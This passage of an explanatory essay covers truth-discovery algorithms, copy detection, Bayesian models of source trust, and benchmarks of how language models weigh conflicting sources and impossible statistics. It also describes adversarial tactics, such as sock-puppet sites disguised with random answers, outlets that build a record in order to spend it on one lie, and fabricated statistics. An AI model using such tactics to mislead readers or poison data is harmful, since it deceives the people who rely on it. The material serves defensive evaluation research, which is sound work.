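In the first round, three outlets name Riga, so its confidence is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Monday also gets 0.875. Tallinn, Tuesday, fire and collision have one outlet each and get 0.5. Outlet A's trust becomes the average of 0.875, 0.875 and 0.5, which is 0.75. Although the outlets split evenly on the cause, fire rises to 0.75 in the second round while collision stays at 0.5, because other outlets confirmed A's port and day.

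The table also shows two weaknesses. The ferry left from only one port, yet Tallinn keeps a confidence of 0.5 even when Riga has reached 0.996. This happens because the formula doesn't account for sources that disagree. The second weakness is that B and C end up with more trust than A only because they said nothing about the hard question, so an outlet can earn a high score by repeating what everyone already accepts.

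Now suppose that D's version is false and its owner opens three more sites, E, F and G, that repeat it word for word. In the first round, Tallinn, Tuesday and collision each get 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.938, compared with 0.875 for Riga and Monday and 0.5 for fire. D and its copies now have the highest trust in the table, at 0.938 each. In the second round their claims reach 0.99998, so the false answer to every question scores highest. If the algorithm instead made rival answers share a total probability of one, the honest outlets' trust would also fall with every round.

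### Detecting copies

Errors spread on the web when sources copy one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned the historians' test for copying into an algorithm. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so accurate sources often agree on the truth, but independent sources rarely give the same false answer.

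Shared false answers are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its values. Two independent sources give the same true answer with probability 0.8² = 0.64. If one copies the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768, so each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2. Independent sources give the same false answer with probability 0.2²/100 = 0.0004. A copier and its original do so with probability about 0.16, so each shared false answer multiplies the odds by about 400. Each disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.2.

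The algorithm then discounts votes from sources that may not be independent. If a source has a 40% chance of being linked to one already counted, and copiers copy 80% of their values, its vote counts as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The algorithm alternates between detecting copying and judging answers, because each step depends on the results of the other.

In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Only the first source, S1, is right about everyone. S4 and S5 copied from S3 and added some errors of their own, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. TruthFinder does no better, and accepts everything S3 claims. The new algorithm first puts the chance that S1 and S2 are linked at 87%, because they share three values, and the chance for each pair among S3, S4 and S5 at 99%. It then discounts the votes accordingly and picks an answer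 for each researcher. According to those answers, S1 and S2 share only true values, so the chance that they are linked drops to 18% in the next round.

That version gets four of the five researchers right. A fuller version, which also estimates each source's accuracy, gets the fifth right in its fourth round. After the first round it rates S3 as slightly more accurate than S1, but by the eleventh it estimates S1's accuracy at 97% and S3's at 40%.

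The algorithm looks for copying from the start. If it counted votes first, a heavily copied source would outvote the others, and the algorithm would treat that source's errors as true and its copies as accurate sources that happened to agree.

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on real listings from 877 online bookstores, checking the authors it chose for 100 books against the books' covers. Simple voting was right for 71% of the books. Estimating sources' accuracy but ignoring copying raised this to 79%, detecting copying but ignoring accuracy gave 83%, and doing both gave 87%. Also allowing for similar spellings brought it to 89%. TruthFinder was right for 83%. In a simulation with many copiers, however, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than simple voting, so a reader who tracks reputations but can't spot copies may be easier to fool than one who just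 counts votes.

These rankings are based on 100 of the 1,263 books in the data. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), which compares twelve truth discovery methods, found that having known answers for only a small part of the data can bias such comparisons, so a gap of a few points shouldn't count for much. Copy detection is also slow. Voting on the bookstore data took a fifth of a second, while the version that scored 87% took about three minutes. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues put the typical slowdown at ten to a hundred times.

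Adversaries can also avoid looking like copies. In another simulation, Dong and colleagues added groups of sources that all gave the same agreed false answer to a target question. Even 1,000 of these sources could not get a single false answer accepted against 25 ordinary sources when they also copied all their other answers from their leader. But six were enough when they filled in half of their other answers at random, which made them look independent. A detector has very little evidence of copying when sources share only a few false answers, mixed in with unrelated random ones.

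### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied truth discovery to the web, aiming to judge pages by whether their facts were right. Search engines had long judged pages partly by who linked to them, which mostly measures popularity.

Software first extracted facts from each page in a fixed form, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The extraction programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so the team had to avoid blaming a page for a program's mistake. Their worked example has eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Obama's nationality as the USA, two give Kenya and two don't mention it. But the programs misread some pages and return "USA" and "Kenya" twelve times each, which looks like a tie.

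The method estimates how often each program misses a fact that is on the page and how often it reports one that isn't. It uses those estimates to work out what each page states, then weighs the pages against each other. If every page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page has a factor of 15, as in the earlier calculation. If four pages state the USA and two state Kenya, the USA has a probability of 0.995 and Kenya 0.004. The method then re-estimates each page's accuracy as the average probability of the facts on it, and repeats the cycle.

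The team ran this on 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages. They checked by hand 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank, Google's link-based score. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

When every source started with the same default accuracy, the average squared error of the main version's probabilities was 0.105. It fell to 0.054 when the team set the starting accuracies by checking each source's facts against Freebase, a public database. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the team also used Freebase to decide which answers were correct when scoring. Still, it suggests that some outside knowledge helps more than refinements to the algorithm. Freebase was itself compiled from what people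 had written, so using it still involves deciding whom to trust.

Twelve of the 100 hand-checked sites failed because too many of their facts were trivial, for example that a Hindi film is in Hindi. The same weakness favoured outlets B and C in the ferry table. The team also had no way to detect copying among billions of pages. The method suits facts such as nationality much better than claims about who fired first, which few pages state in a form that software can extract and no database can settle.

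### Judging sources by one's own beliefs

A single reader faces the same problem as these algorithms. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, imagine Anna, who believes that vaccines don't cause autism and sees an acquaintance claim online that they do. It seems reasonable for Anna to trust the acquaintance less. But if she had thought the acquaintance very reliable, it also seems reasonable for her to doubt her own view a little. Without an outside check, she has to revise her belief about vaccines and her trust in the acquaintance using only those two estimates.

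The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of testimony in 2003. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which asserts the claim with probability 0.5 whether or not it is true. Suppose a reader gives the source a 0.5 chance of being reliable. If the claim is true, the source asserts it with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the claim is false, only a randomiser would assert it, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the likelihood ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

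Two readers who trust the source equally hear it assert the claim. Beforehand, one gave the claim a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8.

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim before | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Belief in the claim after | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Trust in the source before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trust in the source after | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Both readers followed the rules of probability, but one now trusts the source less and the other trusts it more. In this model, a reader's trust rises only if they already thought the claim was more likely to be true than a randomiser was to assert it. If the claim is true, the first reader has lowered their trust in an honest witness for reporting something surprising. A language model that learned its starting beliefs from propaganda would likewise lower its trust in accurate reporters.

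Independent confirmation can restore the lost trust. If three independent sources of this kind all assert the claim, the first reader's belief rises to 0.87 and trust in each source to 0.58, because three randomisers would seldom agree. People seem to reason in a similar way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants at first trusted a source less when it reported something unlikely, as the Bovens and Hartmann model predicts. But if one person runs all three sources, the reader's belief should have stayed at 0.43 and trust at 0.29, and that person has gained trust without earning it.

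Merdes and colleagues tested this kind of updating in simulations. Each simulated reader received ten reports from one source and revised its belief after each one. Two groups of readers also revised their trust in the source. One group used a version of the Bovens and Hartmann model, and the other used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which also allows for a source that systematically asserts the opposite of the truth. For comparison, a third group kept its initial trust of 0.66 throughout.

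The readers who updated their trust were hardly more accurate than those who left it fixed. None of them coped with a systematic liar, not even the readers whose model allowed for one. A reader who starts out mildly trusting the source comes to believe its first few lies, and later lies then agree with those beliefs. This failure matters because a known liar is as informative as an honest source, since one can believe the opposite of what the liar says. Telling the readers how often such claims were true in general helped the Olsson readers estimate trust, but improved the accuracy of their beliefs much less. When such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the readers relied so heavily on that knowledge that they almost ignored the reports.

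If a reader revises their trust in a source after each report and carries the result forward, the final belief depends on the order in which the reports arrived, which is hard to defend. If the reader instead reassesses all the reports together, the order doesn't matter, but the initial guess about reliability still shapes the answer however many reports come in. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that two reasoners can polarise because they began with different views of their sources, even if their views about the claim itself don't affect how they treat the evidence.

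When outcomes become known, we can judge a source by comparing its past claims with what happened, without relying on our prior opinion of it. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test. Everyone eventually learns whether the patient was pregnant, so doctors can measure how often the test was right.

### Sources that build trust in order to spend it

The same arithmetic applies to a newspaper that reports weather and football accurately for years so that readers will believe one false story. Suppose it publishes a story that would help a particular government. A reader who relied on its record might think that an honest outlet would run such a story with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false, a ratio of 80. That would raise the reader's probability that the story is true from 0.2 to 0.95.

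If there is also a 5% chance that the government secretly controls the outlet and would run the story regardless, the probability of publication becomes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.81 if the story is true and 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595 if it is false. The ratio falls to about 14, and the probability of the claim reaches only 0.77. The ratio can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20, however careful the outlet would be if it were honest, because a false story would still appear at least 5% of the time.

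More football results won't reduce that 5%. An honest outlet and a patient adversary would both print the correct scores, so each score has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about who controls the outlet.

In the simulations by Dong and colleagues, the smallest group of liars that could plant a single falsehood had four members. Their leader was accurate on everything else, and the others copied the leader four-fifths of the time and otherwise answered at random, so they looked less like copies. Planting five falsehoods took more than 700 liars, because each additional falsehood gave the detector another shared error to find. The strategy therefore suits an adversary with one important lie to tell, such as a fabricated attack on the eve of a war.

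Rating a source separately for each kind of claim would help, because accuracy about football would then earn no trust on foreign policy. Google's system could do this in principle, by treating each website's claims about each type of fact as a separate source. But 74% of the web addresses in its data supplied fewer than five facts each, too few to judge, so one version of the system pooled small groups of facts from the same site. Pooling is sensible when errors are accidental, but it also lets someone build a reputation on easy subjects and have it count on the subject they intend to lie about.

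Reports that hurt an outlet's suspected owner are more informative. Suppose an honest outlet would publish a particular story that embarrasses the government half the time, and a controlled one only 5% of the time. If the story appears, the chance of control falls from 5% to about 0.5%, and the likelihood ratio of the outlet's next pro-government story rises from 14 to about 53. An adversary can fake this evidence too, by sacrificing a minor official to a scandal, but only by accepting some real damage. The reader therefore has to weigh that damage against what the government would gain from a later lie.

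## Measuring how a model weighs sources that disagree

A developer training a model to weigh testimony needs to measure how well it does so before and after training. Live audits of chatbots can't provide this measurement, because the auditor doesn't control which sources a chatbot finds. Researchers have therefore built tests in which they write the claim, choose its source and change one thing at a time. A model isn't weighing sources if a claim changes its answer as much when attributed to a gossip site as when attributed to a news agency.

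### Learn2Discern

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, describe Learn2Discern, a test made of 4,248 questions with numerical answers. Some are ordinary trivia. Others come from surveys and World Bank tables, and are so obscure that a model probably hasn't memorised the answers. One asks what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Each trial has three steps:

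1. The researchers ask the question and record the model's answer, P₁.
2. They tell the model that a named news outlet said the answer is C, and ask what it thinks now. C is the true answer, T, multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.
3. They record the new answer, P₂.

The outlets are 132 real news sites, chosen to vary in popularity and reliability. Their reliability scores combine several published sets of ratings, which largely agree with one another.

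Ashkinaze and colleagues score the answers against three axioms. The first is source discernment: a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. The score is the rank correlation between the size of the change, |P₁ − P₂|, and the outlet's reliability. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

The next axiom is truth discernment, which means that a model should change its answer more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth. The improvement a claim offers is

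I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|.

Suppose the true answer is 100 and the model's first answer is 150, an error of 50. Adopting a claim of 100 would remove that error, so the improvement, I, is 50. Adopting a claim of 200 would raise the error to 100, so I is 50 − 100 = −50. The score is the rank correlation between I and the size of the change in the model's answer.

The last axiom, correct defence, is that a model with the right answer should keep it when a source contradicts it. The score is the share of right answers that the model keeps. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, most agreed with all three axioms, but this one is debatable because a model can't be certain that its answer is right. A reader who is only 60% sure of something should often change their mind when a reliable source disagrees, so a perfect score could be a sign of stubbornness.

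The researchers ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |

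No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. Newer and larger models did better on truth discernment and kept more of their correct answers, but they were no better at favouring reliable sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model detect claims that conflict with its existing knowledge, whereas judging an outlet's reliability requires specific knowledge that training may not supply.

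The models' responses correlated more strongly with an outlet's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), although both correlations are small. The popularity scores were based on links, like the PageRank scores that put gossip sites near the top in Google's data.

The correlations may understate what the models can do, because they pool questions with very different units, which adds noise and pushes a correlation towards zero. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing pairs of trials that share a question and a multiplier, and counting how often the more reliable outlet produced the larger change. The models scored 51% or 52%, where 50% is chance. Ties count as half, which also pulls the score towards 50%, but even if half the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the more reliable outlet produced the larger change in only 54% of the rest.

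A model could fail this test because it rates outlets inaccurately or because it doesn't act on its ratings. To find out which, the researchers had the models rate each outlet from 0 to 1 before answering, and told them to change their answers more for reliable sources. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they were somewhat accurate but wrong about many outlets. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models often failed to act on a rating they had just written. Because of both faults, the correlation between the changes and the published scores was only 0.09, and a developer would have to train models both to rate outlets accurately and to act on those ratings.

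The models also made the best use of claims when they needed the least help, on the question sets where their own first answers were most accurate.

### Identifying the better source and acting on it

Newer models do much better when the prompt states each source's record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, including several from 2026, on invented situations where two sources contradict each other. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, asked it to choose between the two reports. They then swapped the records and measured how far the choices followed the better record.

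Zhang and colleagues don't say how large this effect should be, but we can calculate it from likelihood ratios. On a question with two possible answers, a source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1, and one that is right seven times in eight has a ratio of 7. If the reports are otherwise equal, a reader should always side with the source that has the better record. Swapping the records should then change the reader's choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

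| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could nearly always identify which source had the better record, but some used that information fully and others not at all. GPT-5.4 almost ignored the records and relied heavily on whether the reports came from separate observations. In the same comparison, GPT-6 Sol relied heavily on the records and almost ignored whether the observations were separate. But in another comparison, where two people passed on either one shared observation or two separate ones, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 points between the two cases. A single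 score for "weighing sources" would hide these differences.

GPT-6 Sol's perfect result doesn't contradict the findings of Learn2Discern, because the two tests measure different skills. Zhang and colleagues put an accurate record in the prompt, although web pages seldom come with an audited one. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave only an outlet's name.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap between knowing and acting in older models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit, fan fiction and other sources. The models could all say which sources were better. They then faced three tasks:

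- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only an untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction that mentions an agency's budget, contains the answer. The model should say that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different figures.
- **Filtering.** The model writes a summary from a reliable document and an unreliable one, and a second model checks whether anything from the unreliable one got in.

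Of the three tasks, the models did worst at ignoring a dubious source. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most almost always repeated the source's figure, even though they were told to ignore untrustworthy sources. They did much better when a reliable document gave a different figure, which is a problem in data voids, where there may be no such document. Models that reason at length before answering did best on all three tasks, while larger models within a family were often no better than smaller ones.

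Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a contradictory detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. The models made more mistakes on these, perhaps because the two articles in a pair are similar in style, unlike Britannica and fan fiction. If so, the models were judging partly by style, which a site posing as a local newspaper can copy.

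A model can also prefer the right source but change its answer by the wrong amount. The models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* followed a source more when its stated accuracy was higher. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) used four-option questions to compare the size of that response with the correct size. If the source's errors are random, a hint from a source with accuracy r has a likelihood ratio of 3r/(1 − r). The ratio is 27 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 1 for a source that is right 25% of the time. Neither of the two models tested, a Qwen and a Gemma, matched these ratios.

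### Repeated text and copied reports

*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on facts about invented people, buildings and companies. Each model had to choose an answer using two tables that named their sources and conflicted on one fact. The researchers measured how much naming the sources shifted the probability of each answer. Most models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. That ranking is reasonable for a date of birth in a civil registry, but much less so for a government's account of its own war.

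The researchers then tested three prompts in which one or two social media users disagreed with a government agency. When two users supported the same answer and the prompt printed their table twice, the models' preferences shifted by 34 points on average, enough to make every model side with the users. When the prompt named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points. When it printed one user's table twice, the shift was 30 points. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, which is close to the reverse of what they should do, because only a second user adds evidence.

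Further training can reduce this error. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. It also worked for kinds of sources missing from the training examples.

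In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open model, gave little extra weight to copied reports. Repeating a report changed its choices by 2 points, and adding a second speaker who relayed the same observation changed them by 6. Replacing the shared observation with a separate one changed them by 59. However, the prompt stated where each report came from, which a reader of forty reworded press releases would have to work out.

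The order of the reports, which should make no difference, also shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.2 points. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, likewise found that document order affected how five models judged scientific claims and news rumours. In a separate study, six models answered almost all health questions correctly after reading helpful documents, but almost none correctly after reading some documents written to mislead. Adding one helpful document to a misleading set improved the answers substantially.

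### Statistics that cannot be right

Adversaries can also make a false claim look well researched. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, wrote workplace chats in which four sources give different estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and asked models to settle on one estimate. In some versions, one source supported its estimate with a sound method and plausible statistics. In others, it gave the same method with statistics that can't be right. In the customer example, an analyst with data on 2,400 customers reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, when a sample that small should give an interval three or four points wide.

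To measure how far a model follows the source, Pradhan and Goley use the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c).

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the estimate of the source under test, and c is the average of the other sources' estimates. An index of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the source under test. In one chat, the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst said 49%, with the impossible interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but still estimated 52–55%, most of the way to the analyst's figure. An answer of 55 gives an index of (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 27/33 = 0.82, and an answer of 52 gives 30/33 = 0.91.

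The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Describing a sound method made them follow a lone dissenter much more, and adding valid statistics increased the effect. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. Technical jargon that didn't fit the task had little effect, so sounding scientific wasn't enough to sway the models.

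When the models reviewed the analyst's message alone, they named the exact flaw in the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. The best model managed only 23% on a marketing statistic that takes specialist knowledge to reject. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so these results show that they can find a flaw when told to look for one, but not that they can tell bad claims from valid ones.

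In the group chats, the models questioned the impossible interval in only 12–29% of cases (GPT-5.4's reasoning was not visible). Even when they did, they endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time.

Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers to tell valid from impossible statistics using the internal activity of the two open models, Qwen and OLMo. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the classifiers scored almost 0.9 when the message appeared alone and under 0.6 when it appeared among other sources. This suggests the models mostly don't check the numbers in a group chat, although their internal activity might still encode whether the statistics are valid in a form the classifiers couldn't detect.

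### What instructions change

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to be careful. Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions. The first, a general request to evaluate the sources critically, had almost no effect. The second told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the exact checks that would expose the false statistics, which no real user could write without knowing the flaw in advance. Each cell in the table below gives the index for impossible statistics, then the index for valid ones.

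| Model | No instruction | Told to verify | Given the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

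Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism. This fairly describes the effect of the instruction to verify on five of the six models, which lowered their trust in valid and impossible statistics by similar amounts, so the gap between the two hardly changed. The exception was Opus 4.5, which became selective, with its gap growing from 0.01 to 0.20.

The conclusion fits the checklist less well, because the gap widened for all six models. But Opus and Sonnet also lost much of their trust in sound statistics, and Qwen and OLMo began trusting both kinds more. These invented companies have no true retention rate, so it is hard to say how far a model should follow a lone dissenter with valid statistics. The gap is therefore more informative than either number alone.

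Instructions had mixed effects in the other tests too. In Learn2Discern, telling models to rate each outlet first raised source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.09. Telling them to treat the task as a probability problem also raised discernment, but made them change their answers too readily and abandon more correct ones. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports only a small gain on TruthfulQA, from 85.03 to 85.19, when gpt-oss-20b assessed the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

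Zhang and colleagues had more success with two Qwen models of 27 billion parameters, which had almost ignored the sources' records. Restating the relevant facts before the final question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points in one model and from 5 to 14 in the other. Organising the facts into a ledger made little further difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In a smaller Qwen model, the effect never exceeded 1 point. The models were told how to use a reliable record that was already in the prompt, which is easier than working out whom to trust.

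### Hearsay, numbers and topics

These tests might count reasonable caution as poor judgement. In Learn2Discern, the model has only the user's word that an outlet made the claim, so it might sensibly discount the claim whichever outlet is named. Jhang found that such wording matters in a test that gave models everyday scenes and a new fact that should make some conclusion more or less likely. GPT-6.1 Sol moved its probability 25 points in the expected direction when the prompt stated the fact directly, and 20 points when the prompt said that "someone said" it. With the "someone said" wording, it also moved in the wrong direction in 12% of cases, compared with 9% when the fact was stated directly. The data record only which direction is correct, so they can't show which size of shift was better.

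Discounting hearsay would make a model move less for every outlet, but it wouldn't explain why the model moves as far for bad outlets as for good ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested the objection by telling GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that a web search had confirmed the outlet's statement, or by showing them the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. With 2,000 trials per condition, the margin of error was also about 0.04, so the test could have missed a small improvement but not a large one.

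Another objection is that models might drift towards any number they have just read. Learn2Discern needs numerical answers because its scores depend on the distance between a claim and the truth. Pradhan and Goley checked for this drift by asking models which source they found most credible, without requesting an estimate. The models chose the source with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% when the same source made a bare claim. *Whose Facts Win?* and the tests by Zhang and colleagues also include facts that aren't numbers, such as a person's profession. None of these tests covers the hardest disputes, such as who ordered an attack and why, where researchers would struggle to establish the right answer.

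The most serious objection is that reliability depends on the topic. Learn2Discern gives each outlet one overall score, and Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that a site like Drugs.com deserves more trust about drugs than about films. They tried to limit the problem by using only news outlets. But a newspaper's general reliability may be weak evidence that it has the right pupil-teacher ratio for Haiti in 1984, so a good judge of sources might also score below 1 on this test.

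In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) studied how far models extend a source's track record on one topic to others. In an invented village, one forecaster had been right about the river level in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. Guan measured how much more strongly models believed a claim when the first forecaster endorsed it than when the second did. For a new river forecast that a reader initially considers 50% likely, the first forecaster's endorsement should raise that to 90% and the second's should leave it at 50%, a difference of 40 points. Across the six models, the difference ranged from 16 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 41 for Qwen3.5-27B.

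Five of the six models also gave weight to the record when judging other natural claims, such as that goat pens had caused a fever, with differences of 18–30 points. The same five (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5-27B) gave it almost no weight when the forecasters blamed spirits, partly because they rated such claims nearly impossible to begin with. When Guan set the story in a world where spirits exist, the gap between natural and spirit claims closed for Qwen but remained for the other four.

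So models take some account of the topic, but a good record of predicting river levels is probably not evidence that a source can diagnose a fever. An adversary who builds trust by being accurate about football, then uses it to mislead about politics, relies on models carrying trust from one topic to another. Llama applied the record to new river forecasts and to almost nothing else, so this tactic would be less likely to fool it, but it would also learn less from an honest expert with related knowledge.

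### A test plan

A developer could combine the best features of these experiments into one test, and run it before and after training:

1. **Generate fresh material for each run.** Invent people and events, as Ahdritz and Kleiman did, or use measurements published after the model's training data ends. Keep some kinds of source and some deceptive tactics out of the training data, so that the test shows whether the skill carries over to new cases.
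2. **Make reliability matter.** Learn2Discern assigns claims to outlets regardless of reliability, so a model that ignored the outlets would lose no accuracy. In the new test, a source described as 90% accurate should be right 90% of the time. Include surprising true claims and plausible false ones.
3. **Ask each question in a separate conversation.** Record the model's probability before it sees the sources, its probability afterwards, and its rating of each source. This separates a model that misjudges sources from one that doesn't use its judgements.
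4. **Change one thing at a time.** Swap the sources' records, reverse the order of the documents, replace independent reports with copies, replace valid statistics with impossible ones, and move a source's record to an unrelated topic.
5. **Score true and false claims separately.** Wrong acceptance is the share of false claims that the model accepts, and wrong rejection is the share of true claims that it rejects.

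The final step is to check that blanket scepticism isn't being mistaken for progress. Suppose the test contains 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and a model accepts any claim it assigns a probability above 0.5. The figures below are invented.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Wrong rejection | Wrong acceptance | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 60 | 10% | 60% | 65% |
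| After training that taught blanket scepticism | 45 | 30 | 55% | 30% | 57.5% |
| After training that taught discernment | 85 | 20 | 15% | 20% | 82.5% |

Both kinds of training cut wrong acceptance by at least half, but the sceptical model now wrongly rejects more than half of the true claims, and its overall accuracy has fallen. Both kinds of training would appear to have worked in an audit that used only false claims, because such an audit cannot measure wrong rejection.

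The developer should report "I don't know" answers separately, because they are right when the only source is a piece of fan fiction but a failure when a reliable document settles the question. The developer should also report the Brier score alongside the two error rates, because a false claim given a probability of 0.51 counts as one wrong acceptance, the same as one given 0.99.

The test also needs many trials. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of about 0.1 between two correlations takes more than 3,000 trials, and detecting a difference of about 0.2 takes roughly 800. A developer who tries a few dozen examples before and after training could easily mistake noise for an improvement.

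## Preparing training text that records who said what

A model's behavior on any such test reflects habits learned in pretraining, where a ministry's press release and a weather station's readings are presented as the same kind of text. Developers can change that text before training the model on it. Suppose a web crawl collects a Pravda article claiming that the Pentagon supervises biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The developer could treat the article in four ways.

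| Treatment | What the model reads in training |
|---|---|
| Filter it out | Nothing |
| Label it | The site's web address, followed by the article |
| Rewrite it | A version that corrects the claim or leaves it out |
| Turn it into a record | A statement that this site made this claim on this date |

### Filtering and rewriting

Filtering suits sources that are nearly always wrong and easy to recognise, and propaganda often meets neither condition. State newspapers usually report the weather accurately, for example, so excluding a list of banned sites would remove some accurate text. It would also miss the many copies of state articles on unrelated websites. In Uyghur, it could remove a sizeable share of the available pages.

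Filtering out propaganda also leaves the model unfamiliar with it. A model that never read a Pravda article in training will first see one when a search tool fetches it, and will have no experience of what the network tends to claim.

In June 2025 Elon Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. xAI doesn't appear to have published a method or a comparison of models trained on the original and rewritten text. In October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Grokipedia gives some idea of what the rewritten text might look like, but it doesn't show that xAI carried out the plan.

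The main objection to rewriting is that it builds in the rewriter's errors. Grok was trained on the uncorrected corpus, so it will change some true statements to match its own mistakes. Suppose 60 pages support a false claim and 40 contradict it. A rewriter that follows the majority turns these into 100 pages in favour, which leaves no evidence of the disagreement in the next model's training text. The pages also still look like 100 separate sources, although one model wrote them all. If LatGPT, the chatbot trained on church text, had rewritten Europe's astronomy books in 1543, it would have replaced Copernicus's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun with the accepted view that the Sun orbits the Earth.

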